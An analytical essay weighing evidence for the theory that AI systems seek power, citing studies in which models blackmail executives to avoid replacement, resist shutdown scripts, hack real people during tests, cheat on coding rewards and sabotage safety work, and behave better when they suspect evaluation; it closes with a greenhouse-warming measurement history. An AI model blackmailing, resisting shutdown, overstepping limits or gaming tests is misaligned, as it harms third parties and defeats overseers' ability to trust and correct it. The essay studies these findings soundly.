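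The texts also support Yudkowsky on an important point, which is that the distinction between understanding and caring predates GPT-4 and so is not an excuse invented afterward. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, warns that a system clever enough to work out what its operators intend must also be built to pursue it. The agenda compares this to people who use contraceptives even though they know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction.

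MIRI's record on timing is worse. In 2010, a commenter wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky praised the line. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to be this good with language so early, and that this changed some of their views. Bostrom made a related mistake in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He warned that developers would have to give an AI the right values before it could easily understand human intentions, because after that it would resist having its goals changed. Models now understand intentions quite well, and developers still retrain them routinely.

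How reassuring this is depends on what good explicit verdicts can be used for. Barnett's critics pointed out that a program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this solves AI safety. His defenders replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model's grasp of human values could be part of the system that makes the decisions. That seems to be an advantage. The need to write human values in code was once a serious reason for pessimism, and people who relied on it should have become more optimistic now that developers don't have to do this. Whether such a model also cares about our values remains open, though some of Yudkowsky's critics reasonably ask what evidence he has that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences without sharing them.

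Successful predictions need the same scrutiny. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argues that MIRI deserves no special credit for predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in their rewards. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Later cases of the same failure therefore did not surprise specialists of any persuasion, and they do not favour MIRI's wider theory over competing views.

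### When a finding carries over

Steinhardt used grokking to show how suddenly a pattern can break, but also argued in 2022 that findings often survive such changes. To know which findings will survive, he thinks you have to work out how to generalise them correctly and what might stop them from holding.

One of his examples is adversarial inputs, which contain small changes that make a neural network fail badly. Researchers discovered them in 2013. Networks have since changed in major ways, such as becoming able to learn new tasks from a few examples, but as far as Steinhardt knew, they all still had this weakness.

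Steinhardt found a longer record in biology. In the mid-twentieth century, some researchers studied viruses that attack bacteria because these were the simplest systems available. Some biologists doubted that such simple systems could teach them much about complex organisms. But the work led to the discovery of enzymes that cut DNA, which became the foundation of genetic engineering, and later studies of bacteria revealed how genes regulate one another in more complex organisms too. Living things share a common ancestry, which helps explain why the findings carried over from one cell to the 30 trillion in a human body. Steinhardt warns, though, that such explanations often become obvious only afterwards.

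This makes his advice harder to follow in advance. One reader noted that the biologists already knew a lot about humans and could look for mechanisms that humans might share. An alien who had seen only bacteria might conclude that intelligent life on Earth reproduces by splitting in two. We are closer to the alien's position when we use today's models to predict superintelligent ones.

Steinhardt's three predictions about machine learning have held up fairly well. Adversarial inputs remain a problem, as he expected, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite the odd behaviour that such prompts can produce in current chatbots. Steinhardt also expected that networks trained on more general data would need fewer examples of each new task, and people now routinely give language models new tasks with no examples.

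His prediction about unfamiliar situations is harder to score. He put neural networks at about 8 on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 10 (exactly what the designers intended), but didn't say how to measure it. He expected their mistakes to be plausible ones, and some have been, such as Gemini's misreading of its task list in the *SysAdmin* tests. He also thought even a weak signal would be enough to push a skilled model in the right direction, but weak signals can also push a model in the wrong one. According to S.K., xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after a company employee wrote an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

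Steinhardt observes that "do what people want" and "fool people into approving" may both be natural things for a network to learn from human feedback. A developer who looks only at the network's outputs can't always tell which it has learned. Steinhardt hopes that tools for examining the inside of a network will make it possible to tell.

Barnett and colleagues offer a reason to expect good behaviour to last. Evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they expect a closer match between what developers train for and what they get. They compare the network to a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest and comes to condemn it too. Another commenter on the Forum replied that developers choose only a fairly simple measure of success and a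 standard rule for updating the network, and the individual adjustments follow automatically. This reply weakens the argument considerably, because fine adjustments help only if the measure of success distinguishes good motives from motives that merely look good.

The essay's more practical argument is that models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5, as OpenAI released them, saw problems and fixed them. Models kept behaving well through several large jumps in ability, which is real evidence that more ability doesn't automatically make them harder to control. But none of those jumps gave a model a serious chance of taking control. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI is about as hard to shut down as Microsoft but can't take over the world. Good behaviour from those systems would be much better evidence than good behaviour from today's chatbots, unless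 the systems behaved well only because they were waiting for a better chance.

### Is AI too different for precedents to apply?

Some sceptics made a broader complaint in 2026. They said that believers in AI risk answer every reassuring precedent with "AI is different". When told that past technologies did not escape human control, believers reply that superintelligence belongs to no earlier class of technology, and when told that physical obstacles slow everything down, they reply that a sufficiently intelligent system will get around them. The sceptics objected that because nobody has specified the future system in detail, believers can say it differs from any precedent in whatever way their argument requires. They added that historians still disagree about the causes of well-documented events, so we should expect deductions about an unprecedented system to be even less reliable.

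Defenders reply that some precedents are poor guides. Electricity, television and the internet did not automate all intellectual work, but this is weak evidence about whether AI will, because AI has a much clearer way of doing so. They see no good alternative to conceptual argument for judging whether AI might disempower humanity, though they accept that such argument often goes wrong.

The reply works when it is based on a mechanism that the older cases lacked. Automation meets that standard, and so does Tarsney's claim about opportunity, which also implies that people should watch how systems behave as their chances of gaining power improve. "It will be much more intelligent" isn't enough by itself, because it could explain away any result. The same standard applies to frightening precedents. Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as a guide to what training will produce, and others point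 to what *Homo sapiens* did to other species. If AI is too different for the history of technology to be reassuring, anyone who uses these comparisons has to explain why the differences don't undermine them too.

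## Does misbehaviour in tests count for the theory?

In the worked example, clear misbehaviour by today's models raised belief in the power-seeking theory from 20% to about 91%, on the assumption that such misbehaviour had only a 1% chance of appearing if the theory was false. If that chance is really 20%, the likelihood ratio falls from 40 to 2, and belief rises only to 33%. So the weight a laboratory result deserves depends on how likely other causes were to produce it.

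### Blackmail at the office

After Claude 4 threatened in a test to reveal a supervisor's affair, Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers and published the results as *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, had a business goal, and learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used it 80% of the time. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate, but not to zero.

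A rival explanation is that the model was role-playing. The emails gave it a secret it could use for blackmail, a deadline and almost no other way to protect its goal, much like the plot of a thriller. Some models seem to have treated the scenario as an exercise with an intended answer. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how AI systems respond to being judged, describes work by Google DeepMind researchers in which Gemini's written reasoning described the scenario as "a classic puzzle setup" with blackmail as the solution.

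Anthropic tried to check whether Claude Opus 4 was only playing along with a story. It sorted the runs by what the model had written about the scenario. The model blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it had concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it had concluded that it was in a test. If it had only been playing along, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was in a test. But Anthropic did not assign those beliefs at random, so the runs in which the model believed the scenario was real may have differed in other ways too.

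The test shows that models from many developers can choose a harmful means to a goal without anyone telling them to. It provides little evidence of how often they would do so in an office where they could also email the executive to object.

### A shutdown test and its re-run

Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiment used maths problems and a switch-off script, and didn't need a story about an affair. They counted a model as resisting if it answered more questions after the warning. They ran more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the script in up to 97% of trials even when the prompt explicitly told them not to.

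The prompt's instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown were still incompatible. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that models were simply putting the task first. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they re-ran the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Gemini stopped resisting, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini when given the same wording.

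Thorstad is similarly cautious about the original experiment. He thinks most of the results from twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance, and he questions whether the models had both a clear request and clear reasons for it. Ambiguity may not fully explain the resistance, though. Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules. A model that was only trying to work out whose instruction mattered most should probably have obeyed it more often there.

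The re-run makes it hard to believe that these models valued staying on for its own sake, since one added sentence would probably not remove such a preference. But the theory doesn't depend on that preference, because Bostrom's agent stays on to finish something, and the original trials fit a mild form of this description. The re-run shows that a plain instruction can override the tendency, at least when little depends on the maths problems.

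### The ape-language comparison

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a more general case against this kind of research. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They compare research on "scheming", which means pursuing unintended goals covertly and strategically, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

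A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised such animals almost as their own children wrote down the most impressive moments and took them as evidence of real language. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who hoped to show the same thing with a chimp named Nim, recorded and counted every exchange. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

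Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming, starting with its reliance on anecdotes. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

The critics also think many studies lack proper controls. One study of chess reported that models "hack" the game when they face a much stronger opponent. The critics accept this for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted as hacking some moves that were only unexpected and may just have been bad.

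Their third complaint is that nobody has said clearly what would count as scheming. A model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down sounds menacing, but a model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better might waver in much the same way, and nobody would see that as a threat to humanity.

Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to language that takes intentions for granted. One example of such language is in the survey material of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), where a summary of Anthropic's office test attributes the models' acts to "deliberate strategic reasoning". They would rather compare the model to an actor. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly may injure his rivals on stage, but this doesn't tell us how he treats people at home.

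They anticipate several replies, including that if the danger is catastrophic, a single clear case might be enough to show that it is possible. They answer with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern of them can show which. They also reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the stakes are high. That seems right for deciding what to believe, but not necessarily for deciding what to do. They concede that their comparison between AI and apes breaks down in one respect, because apes were not becoming more capable every few months.

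The critique lowers the likelihood ratio of many individual results, but it doesn't turn them into evidence of safety. *SysAdmin* and *Instrumental Choices* are probably the AI studies that come closest to Terrace's count. His count left almost nothing of the original claim, whereas theirs left a few per cent.

### An attack on real people

In July 2026, AISI found that a model's actions in a test can affect the real world when the model doesn't know where the test ends, or acts as if it doesn't. The institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had live internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real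 people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. (They also work at AISI, and Järviniemi had co-written one of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticise.) Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

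This weakens the role-play explanation. Believing it was in a game excuses a model only if it had decent reasons for that belief and would have stopped without it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models' behaviour was more excusable. The models broke into real outside systems during security tests after the testers had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had made that false. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This is reassuring evidence that such incidents are uncommon, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because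 the model probably had no comparable opportunity in most of those transcripts.

None of these cases shows a model trying to gain control for itself. Anthropic says Mythos 5's reckless actions were "in service of a user's goals", and that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that the actions were out of bounds. Instrumental convergence also applies to goals that come from a user, so the incidents give some support to the weak version of the theory, on which agents overstep limits when they can and it helps them reach a goal, but very little to the strong version.

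### Cheating that spreads

Tests of finished models can't easily show where bad behaviour comes from. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied this by training a model themselves. They first gave it documents describing ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem. They then trained it with rewards on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing tasks where cheating would work.

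The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

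The most informative result comes from another version of the training, in which the instructions said that cheating was acceptable. The model cheated just as much, but most of the other bad conduct did not appear. This suggests that cheating alone did not cause the other bad conduct. The model seems to have learned from human writing that people who cheat against the rules tend to do other bad things too, and to have become more like such a character in general.

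The experiment has the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. They praise an earlier study of a similar effect, in which training on a narrow task made models misbehave broadly, for testing carefully when the effect generalises. The experiment can't show how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers picked tasks that invited cheating and taught the model how to cheat. It mainly supports the premise that AI systems' goals may differ from ours, because a developer's own rewards produced tendencies that the developer did not want. It doesn't show that those tendencies lead models to seek power. The remedy also took surprisingly little effort, which counts against the view that such failures are deep and hard to correct.

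### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares treat blackmail and cheating like this as early signs of strange, inhuman preferences. Barnett and colleagues see the same examples as human failings. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and models learned from the great deal that people have written about it. If so, the failures would support Barnett and colleagues' view that training produces minds roughly like ours, including some of the unpleasant parts.

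The training study favours the human reading. A model that has absorbed human ideas about rule-breaking would have an obvious reason to care whether its instructions called cheating acceptable, but a model with alien motives would not. Better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares is that nonsensical prompts can make chatbots behave very oddly, which has no good human parallel. The results on Mythos 5 could be read either way. A model can state that an action would harm real people and then take it, which is unsettling, but people also do things they have just called wrong.

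The misbehaviour's resemblance to human behaviour is weaker evidence than either side suggests. If instrumental convergence holds, an agent that wanted to count grains of sand and an agent that wanted a promotion would both have a reason to blackmail the person about to remove them, so we can't tell from the blackmail whether the agent's goal is human or alien. It would be much stronger evidence if a model consistently pursued a strange goal across many unrelated tasks, even when this made it worse at the task it had been given, but none of these experiments found such a goal.

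Human-like motives would still not be entirely reassuring, because most people who never try to seize permanent control over others have not had the chance. If models resemble people, the strong version is less likely to be true of typical systems, and the worry becomes what a human-like system would do with far more power than any person has held.

### Fewer failures, more suspicion

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He has a simpler mechanism in mind. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned this might cheat on a task when nobody seems to be checking. It might also learn to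 recognise when someone is checking, and then its test results would improve.

Some test results improved greatly in late 2026. Help Net Security reported in November that, in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

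Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it may be in a test, rose over the same period. Fortune (2025) had already reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was in a test, and by late 2026 such awareness was much more common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which, in 96% of runs, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. Anthropic's audits also looked for signs inside the model that this awareness had affected a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of transcripts showed strong signs of this for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

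Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Imagine a model with the same underlying tendency as Mythos 5, so that it would misbehave in 39% of scenarios, except that it holds back whenever it considers that it might be in a test. If it does this 96% of the time, its measured rate will be 39% of the remaining 4%, or about 1.6%. That is lower than the 3.1% that Anthropic measured, even though nothing about the tendency has changed. (The two percentages come from different tests, and considering a possibility is not the same as believing it, so this is only an illustration.)

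Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is really safer. If it is safer, the probability that tests find a low rate of misbehaviour is 0.9. If it isn't, and it can't recognise tests, the probability of a low rate is perhaps 0.05. The likelihood ratio is then 18, and by Bayes' rule a low rate raises belief in real improvement to 95%. If an unimproved model could recognise most tests and behave well in them, the second probability might be 0.6. The ratio would then be 1.5, and belief would rise only to 60%.

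There is direct evidence that a model can misbehave less when it suspects it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers weakened the internal features the model used to represent fake or suspicious content. The model then voiced less suspicion and misbehaved more.

In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found a similar effect by changing only the prompt. The task had a tempting shortcut, and the post tested the effect of adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 7% of the time instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2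 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, so the result probably bears on both.

According to the same post, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated at all on most of the tasks in peralice's wider benchmark. The few runs that the automatic graders flagged looked like false alarms at first, but closer inspection showed that the model had misreported which numbers its code used. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it fits Christiano's worry well, because the behaviour improved most where the test was easiest to recognise.

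It is less clear that such models can tell tests from real use, since they may suspect tests everywhere. peralice originally called the post *Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid*, then changed the title after a reader's comment and wrote that the original title might not be true. The possibility still deserves attention because the 96% figure comes entirely from tests. If Mythos 5.2 also wonders about tests in 96% of its real work, the figure is not evidence that it can tell the two apart.

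Ivanov, another LessWrong contributor, thinks that a model which always expects a test is "not that bad", because it would have no reason to behave differently in real use and tests would remain informative. Other evidence suggests that at least some models can tell tests from real use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistook real work for a test. Summerfield and colleagues add that a model's ability to sort other people's transcripts into tests and real conversations does not show that it recognises its own situation.

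Awareness of being tested does not always make models look better, either. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models facing similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. This may explain why peralice's added line had such a large effect, since it told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour. It also fits Gemini's behaviour, which went ahead with the blackmail because it treated the scenario as a puzzle.

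So a model's rate of misbehaviour in tests may understate or overstate its rate in use. Developers can reduce both errors by checking test results against what happens in use. OpenAI reports that when it built tests from real incidents, improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. For Mythos 5.2, the most useful missing figure is how much awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of this. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in re-creations of the hacking exercise because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

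On the late version of the theory, power-seeking begins when a system has a real chance of success. Even a model that suspects tests everywhere could pose a problem for testing this version. Testers can closely imitate an ordinary office or a coding task, but they can't safely offer a model real control over anything important. A very capable system might notice the difference, and its record in tests would then be least informative about the situation the theory is mainly about.

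## Greenhouse warming against a laboratory tube and a satellite record

Tests that differ from the situation a theory describes have misled careful people before. Measurements twice seemed to contradict the theory that carbon dioxide warms the Earth, first from a laboratory tube in 1900 and then from weather satellites in the 1990s. The theory was right about the direction of the effect both times. The tube experiment measured something that mattered much less than people thought, while the satellite record measured the right thing but with errors about as large as the predicted effect.

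### A calculation from moonlight

The Earth gains heat from sunlight and loses it to space as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide and water vapour let most sunlight through but absorb infrared, so they slow the loss. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how the Earth's temperature would change with the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Nobody had observed carbon dioxide warming a planet, so his argument was theoretical.

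*By the Light of the Silvery Moon* (Archer and Pierrehumbert, 2011), a commentary on Arrhenius's 1896 paper, explains how he estimated the warming from carbon dioxide. The astronomer Samuel Langley had measured the infrared in moonlight on many nights. Moonlight crosses more air when the moon is low, and some nights are more humid than others, so Arrhenius could compare the nights to estimate how much infrared carbon dioxide and water vapor each absorbed. He then balanced the incoming and outgoing energy by hand for each latitude and season, treating the atmosphere as a single layer. He calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 6 °C. He was mainly interested in the ice ages. He thought people would take about 1,000 years to double the carbon dioxide by burning coal.

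### Koch's tube

The physicist Knut Ångström doubted that extra carbon dioxide could have much effect. *A Saturated Gassy Argument* (Weart and Pierrehumbert, 2007) describes an experiment he assigned to an assistant, Herr J. Koch, in 1900. Koch sent infrared radiation through a 30 cm tube of carbon dioxide, then removed a third of the gas and measured again. The amount of radiation that got through hardly changed.

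Ångström concluded that the absorption was saturated. A gas absorbs infrared only at certain wavelengths, and once there is enough gas to absorb nearly everything at those wavelengths, adding more has almost no effect. In *Part II*, Pierrehumbert (writing as raypierre, 2007) compares this to children beside a conveyor belt of mixed sweets who eat only the red ones. If two children already eat every red sweet, a third makes no difference. The atmosphere contains as much carbon dioxide as a tube of the pure gas about 2.5 metres long, so if absorption had levelled off within 30 cm, it should have levelled off in the atmosphere too.

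This was a good argument given what people knew, and water vapour seemed to strengthen it. Water vapour is far more abundant than carbon dioxide, and with the instruments of the time the two gases seemed to absorb the same broad bands of wavelengths. A commentary in the *Monthly Weather Review* in June 1901 used Ångström's result to warn geologists against relying on Arrhenius. According to Weart and Pierrehumbert, even scientists who had been enthusiastic about the theory decided it was wrong, and research on the question stagnated.

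Arrhenius (1913), in *Widerlegung der physikalischen Einwände gegen die Kohlensäuretheorie* (a refutation of the physical objections to his theory), attributed the disagreement mostly to the heat source used in the experiments. His opponents had used bodies at 100 to 300 °C and observed radiation at short wavelengths. The Earth's surface is at about 16 °C and radiates most strongly at around 10 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). In his experiments with a source at the Earth's temperature, carbon dioxide could absorb more than 30% of the heat, whereas Ångström had put the limit at 16%.

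They also disagreed about pressure. Koch found that carbon dioxide absorbed less at the very low pressure it would have on its own in the air than when compressed to full atmospheric pressure, as in Arrhenius's tests. But Ångström himself showed in 1908 that absorption depends on the total pressure of the surrounding air rather than the carbon dioxide's own pressure, which removed most of this objection. Arrhenius thought the dispute was probably over by then, but he was too optimistic. He was replying to a geologist named Kayser, who had written in recent textbooks that newer research had made Arrhenius's assumptions "completely untenable".

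Arrhenius was right that a hot source was a poor substitute for the Earth. Koch's measurement was also uninformative because both sides should have expected a nearly unchanged reading, so its likelihood ratio was near 1. He reported that the radiation getting through rose by no more than 0.4%, and Pierrehumbert calculated from modern data that the correct figure was only about 1%. Ångström apparently judged the change insignificant by its size alone, without asking how large a change Arrhenius's theory predicted for this tube. Pierrehumbert thinks that, even with their primitive instruments, Koch and Ångström would probably have found the correct relationship if they had compared amounts of gas ranging from a 10 cm tube to a 1 metre one.

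### Where the heat escapes

The deeper mistake was to treat the atmosphere as if it were a single sheet of glass. The Earth's temperature depends on how much heat leaves the top of the atmosphere, and Weart and Pierrehumbert explain how extra carbon dioxide reduces it:

1. The ground gives off infrared. The air above it absorbs much of this, warms up, and radiates both upwards and downwards. The next layer of air does the same.
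2. Air gets thinner and colder with height. Eventually there is so little gas overhead that radiation can escape into space.
3. Adding carbon dioxide puts more gas above that level, so some of the radiation that used to escape no longer does. On average, heat now escapes from higher up.
4. The higher air is colder, and colder air radiates less. The planet now loses less energy than it receives from the sun.
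5. The air below and the surface warm until the higher level is warm enough to restore the balance.

Koch's experiment bears on the first step. Even if the air near the ground already absorbed all the infrared it could, the other four steps would still happen, because they depend on the thin air higher up.

Some round textbook figures show the size of the effect. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and something that radiates 240 watts per square metre has a temperature of about 255 K (−18 °C). That is the temperature of the air roughly 5 km up. Weart and Pierrehumbert say that doubling carbon dioxide changes the balance by about 4 watts per square metre. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so a 1% rise in temperature increases it by about 4%. The warming needed to restore the balance is then

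$$\Delta T \approx \frac{T}{4}\times\frac{\Delta F}{F} = \frac{255}{4}\times\frac{4}{240} \approx 1.1\ \text{°C}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature at which the planet radiates, $F$ is the energy it radiates and $\Delta F$ is the shortfall. Air cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so this is the same as raising the average height from which the radiation escapes by about 160 metres. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which absorbs infrared, and Archer and Pierrehumbert say this roughly doubles the warming.

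The saturation argument was also wrong about carbon dioxide's absorption. Before industrialisation, absorption was saturated only between about 13.5 and 17 microns, according to raypierre. Carbon dioxide absorbs more weakly on either side of that range, so adding more widens the saturated band. This matters even though water vapour also absorbs infrared, because the upper air is very dry. At low pressure, water vapour also absorbs in narrow lines, with gaps where carbon dioxide can absorb.

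But Ångström was right that absorption levels off. Pierrehumbert calculates that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 50 °C if the gas absorbed all wavelengths equally well. The partial saturation Ångström noticed makes the warming much smaller, but doesn't eliminate it.

This took about half a century to become clear. In the 1930s, the physicist E. O. Hulburt made a fairly good calculation that nobody noticed. During the 1940s, military officers paid for research on the upper air where bombers flew and on the infrared that might reveal enemy aircraft, which led to much better measurements. In the 1950s, the physicist Gilbert Plass used the new data and digital computers to calculate the radiation layer by layer and wavelength by wavelength, and announced that adding carbon dioxide could warm the Earth by a degree or so. His calculation neglected important effects, such as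 the heat that rising air carries upwards, but it persuaded the few scientists who paid attention that the question was worth studying.

A careful observer in 1901 had at least two reasons to trust Arrhenius. First, Koch's tube contained gas at a single pressure, whereas the theory was about an atmosphere that thins out to nothing with height. Second, Arrhenius used Langley's measurements of moonlight that had crossed the whole atmosphere. These data were crude, but they came from conditions much closer to those in dispute. Archer and Pierrehumbert point out that if the gases in the atmosphere had been more saturated, Langley would have seen less difference between a high moon and a low one, and Arrhenius's estimates of absorption would have been smaller.

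### Too little warming overhead

By the late 1980s, computer models also predicted where the climate should warm most. In the tropics, warm, moist air rises, and its water vapour condenses and releases heat high up. A warmer surface puts more vapour into the air, so the air above should warm more than the surface. Santer, Wigley and colleagues (2005), in *Amplification of Surface Temperature Trends and Variability in the Tropical Atmosphere*, estimated that the lower troposphere, the part of the atmosphere nearest the ground, should warm about 1.3 times as much as the surface.

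In 1990, Roy Spencer of NASA and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville published a global temperature record from weather satellites that showed no overall warming or cooling from 1979 to 1988. Bangor Daily News' *Weather data shows no sign of greenhouse global warming* reported that Spencer and Christy would need at least another decade of data to detect a trend, and Christy warned that any ten years might be unrepresentative. *Microwave sounding units and global warming*, a published comment on their work, also argued that one decade was too short.

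More data made the conflict worse. By 1995, the satellite record showed the lower troposphere cooling by about 0.05 °C per decade, while ground thermometers showed warming. This was a more serious challenge than Koch's tube, because the satellites observed most of the real atmosphere rather than gas in a laboratory.

Sceptics were less cautious than Spencer and Christy had been. In a 1998 commentary, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recalled a climate scientist's 1990 remark that the next ten years would tell the story, and gave as the answer "a slight (but statistically significant) cooling trend in the satellite data". It also mocked "a California rocket scientist" who was about to publish a correction. *Et Tu LT?* (Gavin, 2005) quotes another sceptic who could not "put much faith into theoretical computer models" while satellites showed no warming.

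Preferring observations to models is sensible when the observations are reliable. But the satellites measured air temperature indirectly, and turning their readings into a trend required a good deal of theory and several corrections.

### Three errors in the satellite record

The instruments measure microwaves from oxygen, which get stronger as the air warms. Each scan includes steep views, almost straight down, and slanting views towards the edges, which pick up more radiation from higher air. Spencer and Christy combined them to isolate the lower troposphere. Mears and Wentz, in *A New Lower Tropospheric Temperature Dataset Using Microwave Sounding Unit Measurements*, give the formula, which simplifies to

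$$T_{\text{lower}} = 4\,T_{\text{steep}} - 3\,T_{\text{slanting}}$$

The subtraction removes most of the signal from higher in the atmosphere, but it also magnifies errors. If only the slanting views contain a false warming of 0.04 °C per decade, the formula turns it into a false cooling of 0.12 °C per decade.

In 1998, Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel found an error of about this size. Down To Earth's *Skeptics lose their main foothold in the global warming debate* reported that drag from the thin upper atmosphere was lowering the satellites by an average of 1.2 km a year. This changed the angle of the slanting views, so they took in slightly lower and warmer air. Christy agreed that "the effect is real", but said he had found three other factors that offset it, leaving a cooling of 0.01 °C per decade. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Study Challenging Validity of Satellite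 Global Temperature Data Flawed* (1998) also objected that Wentz and Schabel had ignored sources of false warming, and that weather balloons agreed with the original satellite record. The first objection was fair, since other corrections remained to be made.

Mears, Schabel and Wentz (2003), in *A Reanalysis of the MSU Channel 2 Tropospheric Temperature Record*, reprocessed the raw data for the middle troposphere. They found much more warming than Spencer and Christy had, mostly because of one satellite, NOAA-9. Each instrument calibrates itself against a warm target on board, and its readings vary slightly with the target's temperature. The two teams agreed fairly well on how much to correct for this on most satellites, but for NOAA-9 Spencer and Christy used a correction factor of 0.095 and Mears's team used about 0.02. NOAA-9 linked the earlier satellites to the later ones and overlapped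 with its successor for only about three months, so this difference accounted for about 0.07 °C per decade of the disagreement. Spencer and Christy had left out short overlaps when estimating the factor, while Mears's team used all of them, and a reasonable person could have preferred either method in advance.

The third error was a plain mistake. A satellite's passes over a given place gradually drift to a different time of day. NOAA-11, for example, drifted from 3 p.m. to 7.30 p.m. in the early 1990s, so it came to record evening temperatures instead of afternoon ones. Spencer and Christy estimated the correction for this drift by comparing the two sides of each scan, where local times differ slightly.

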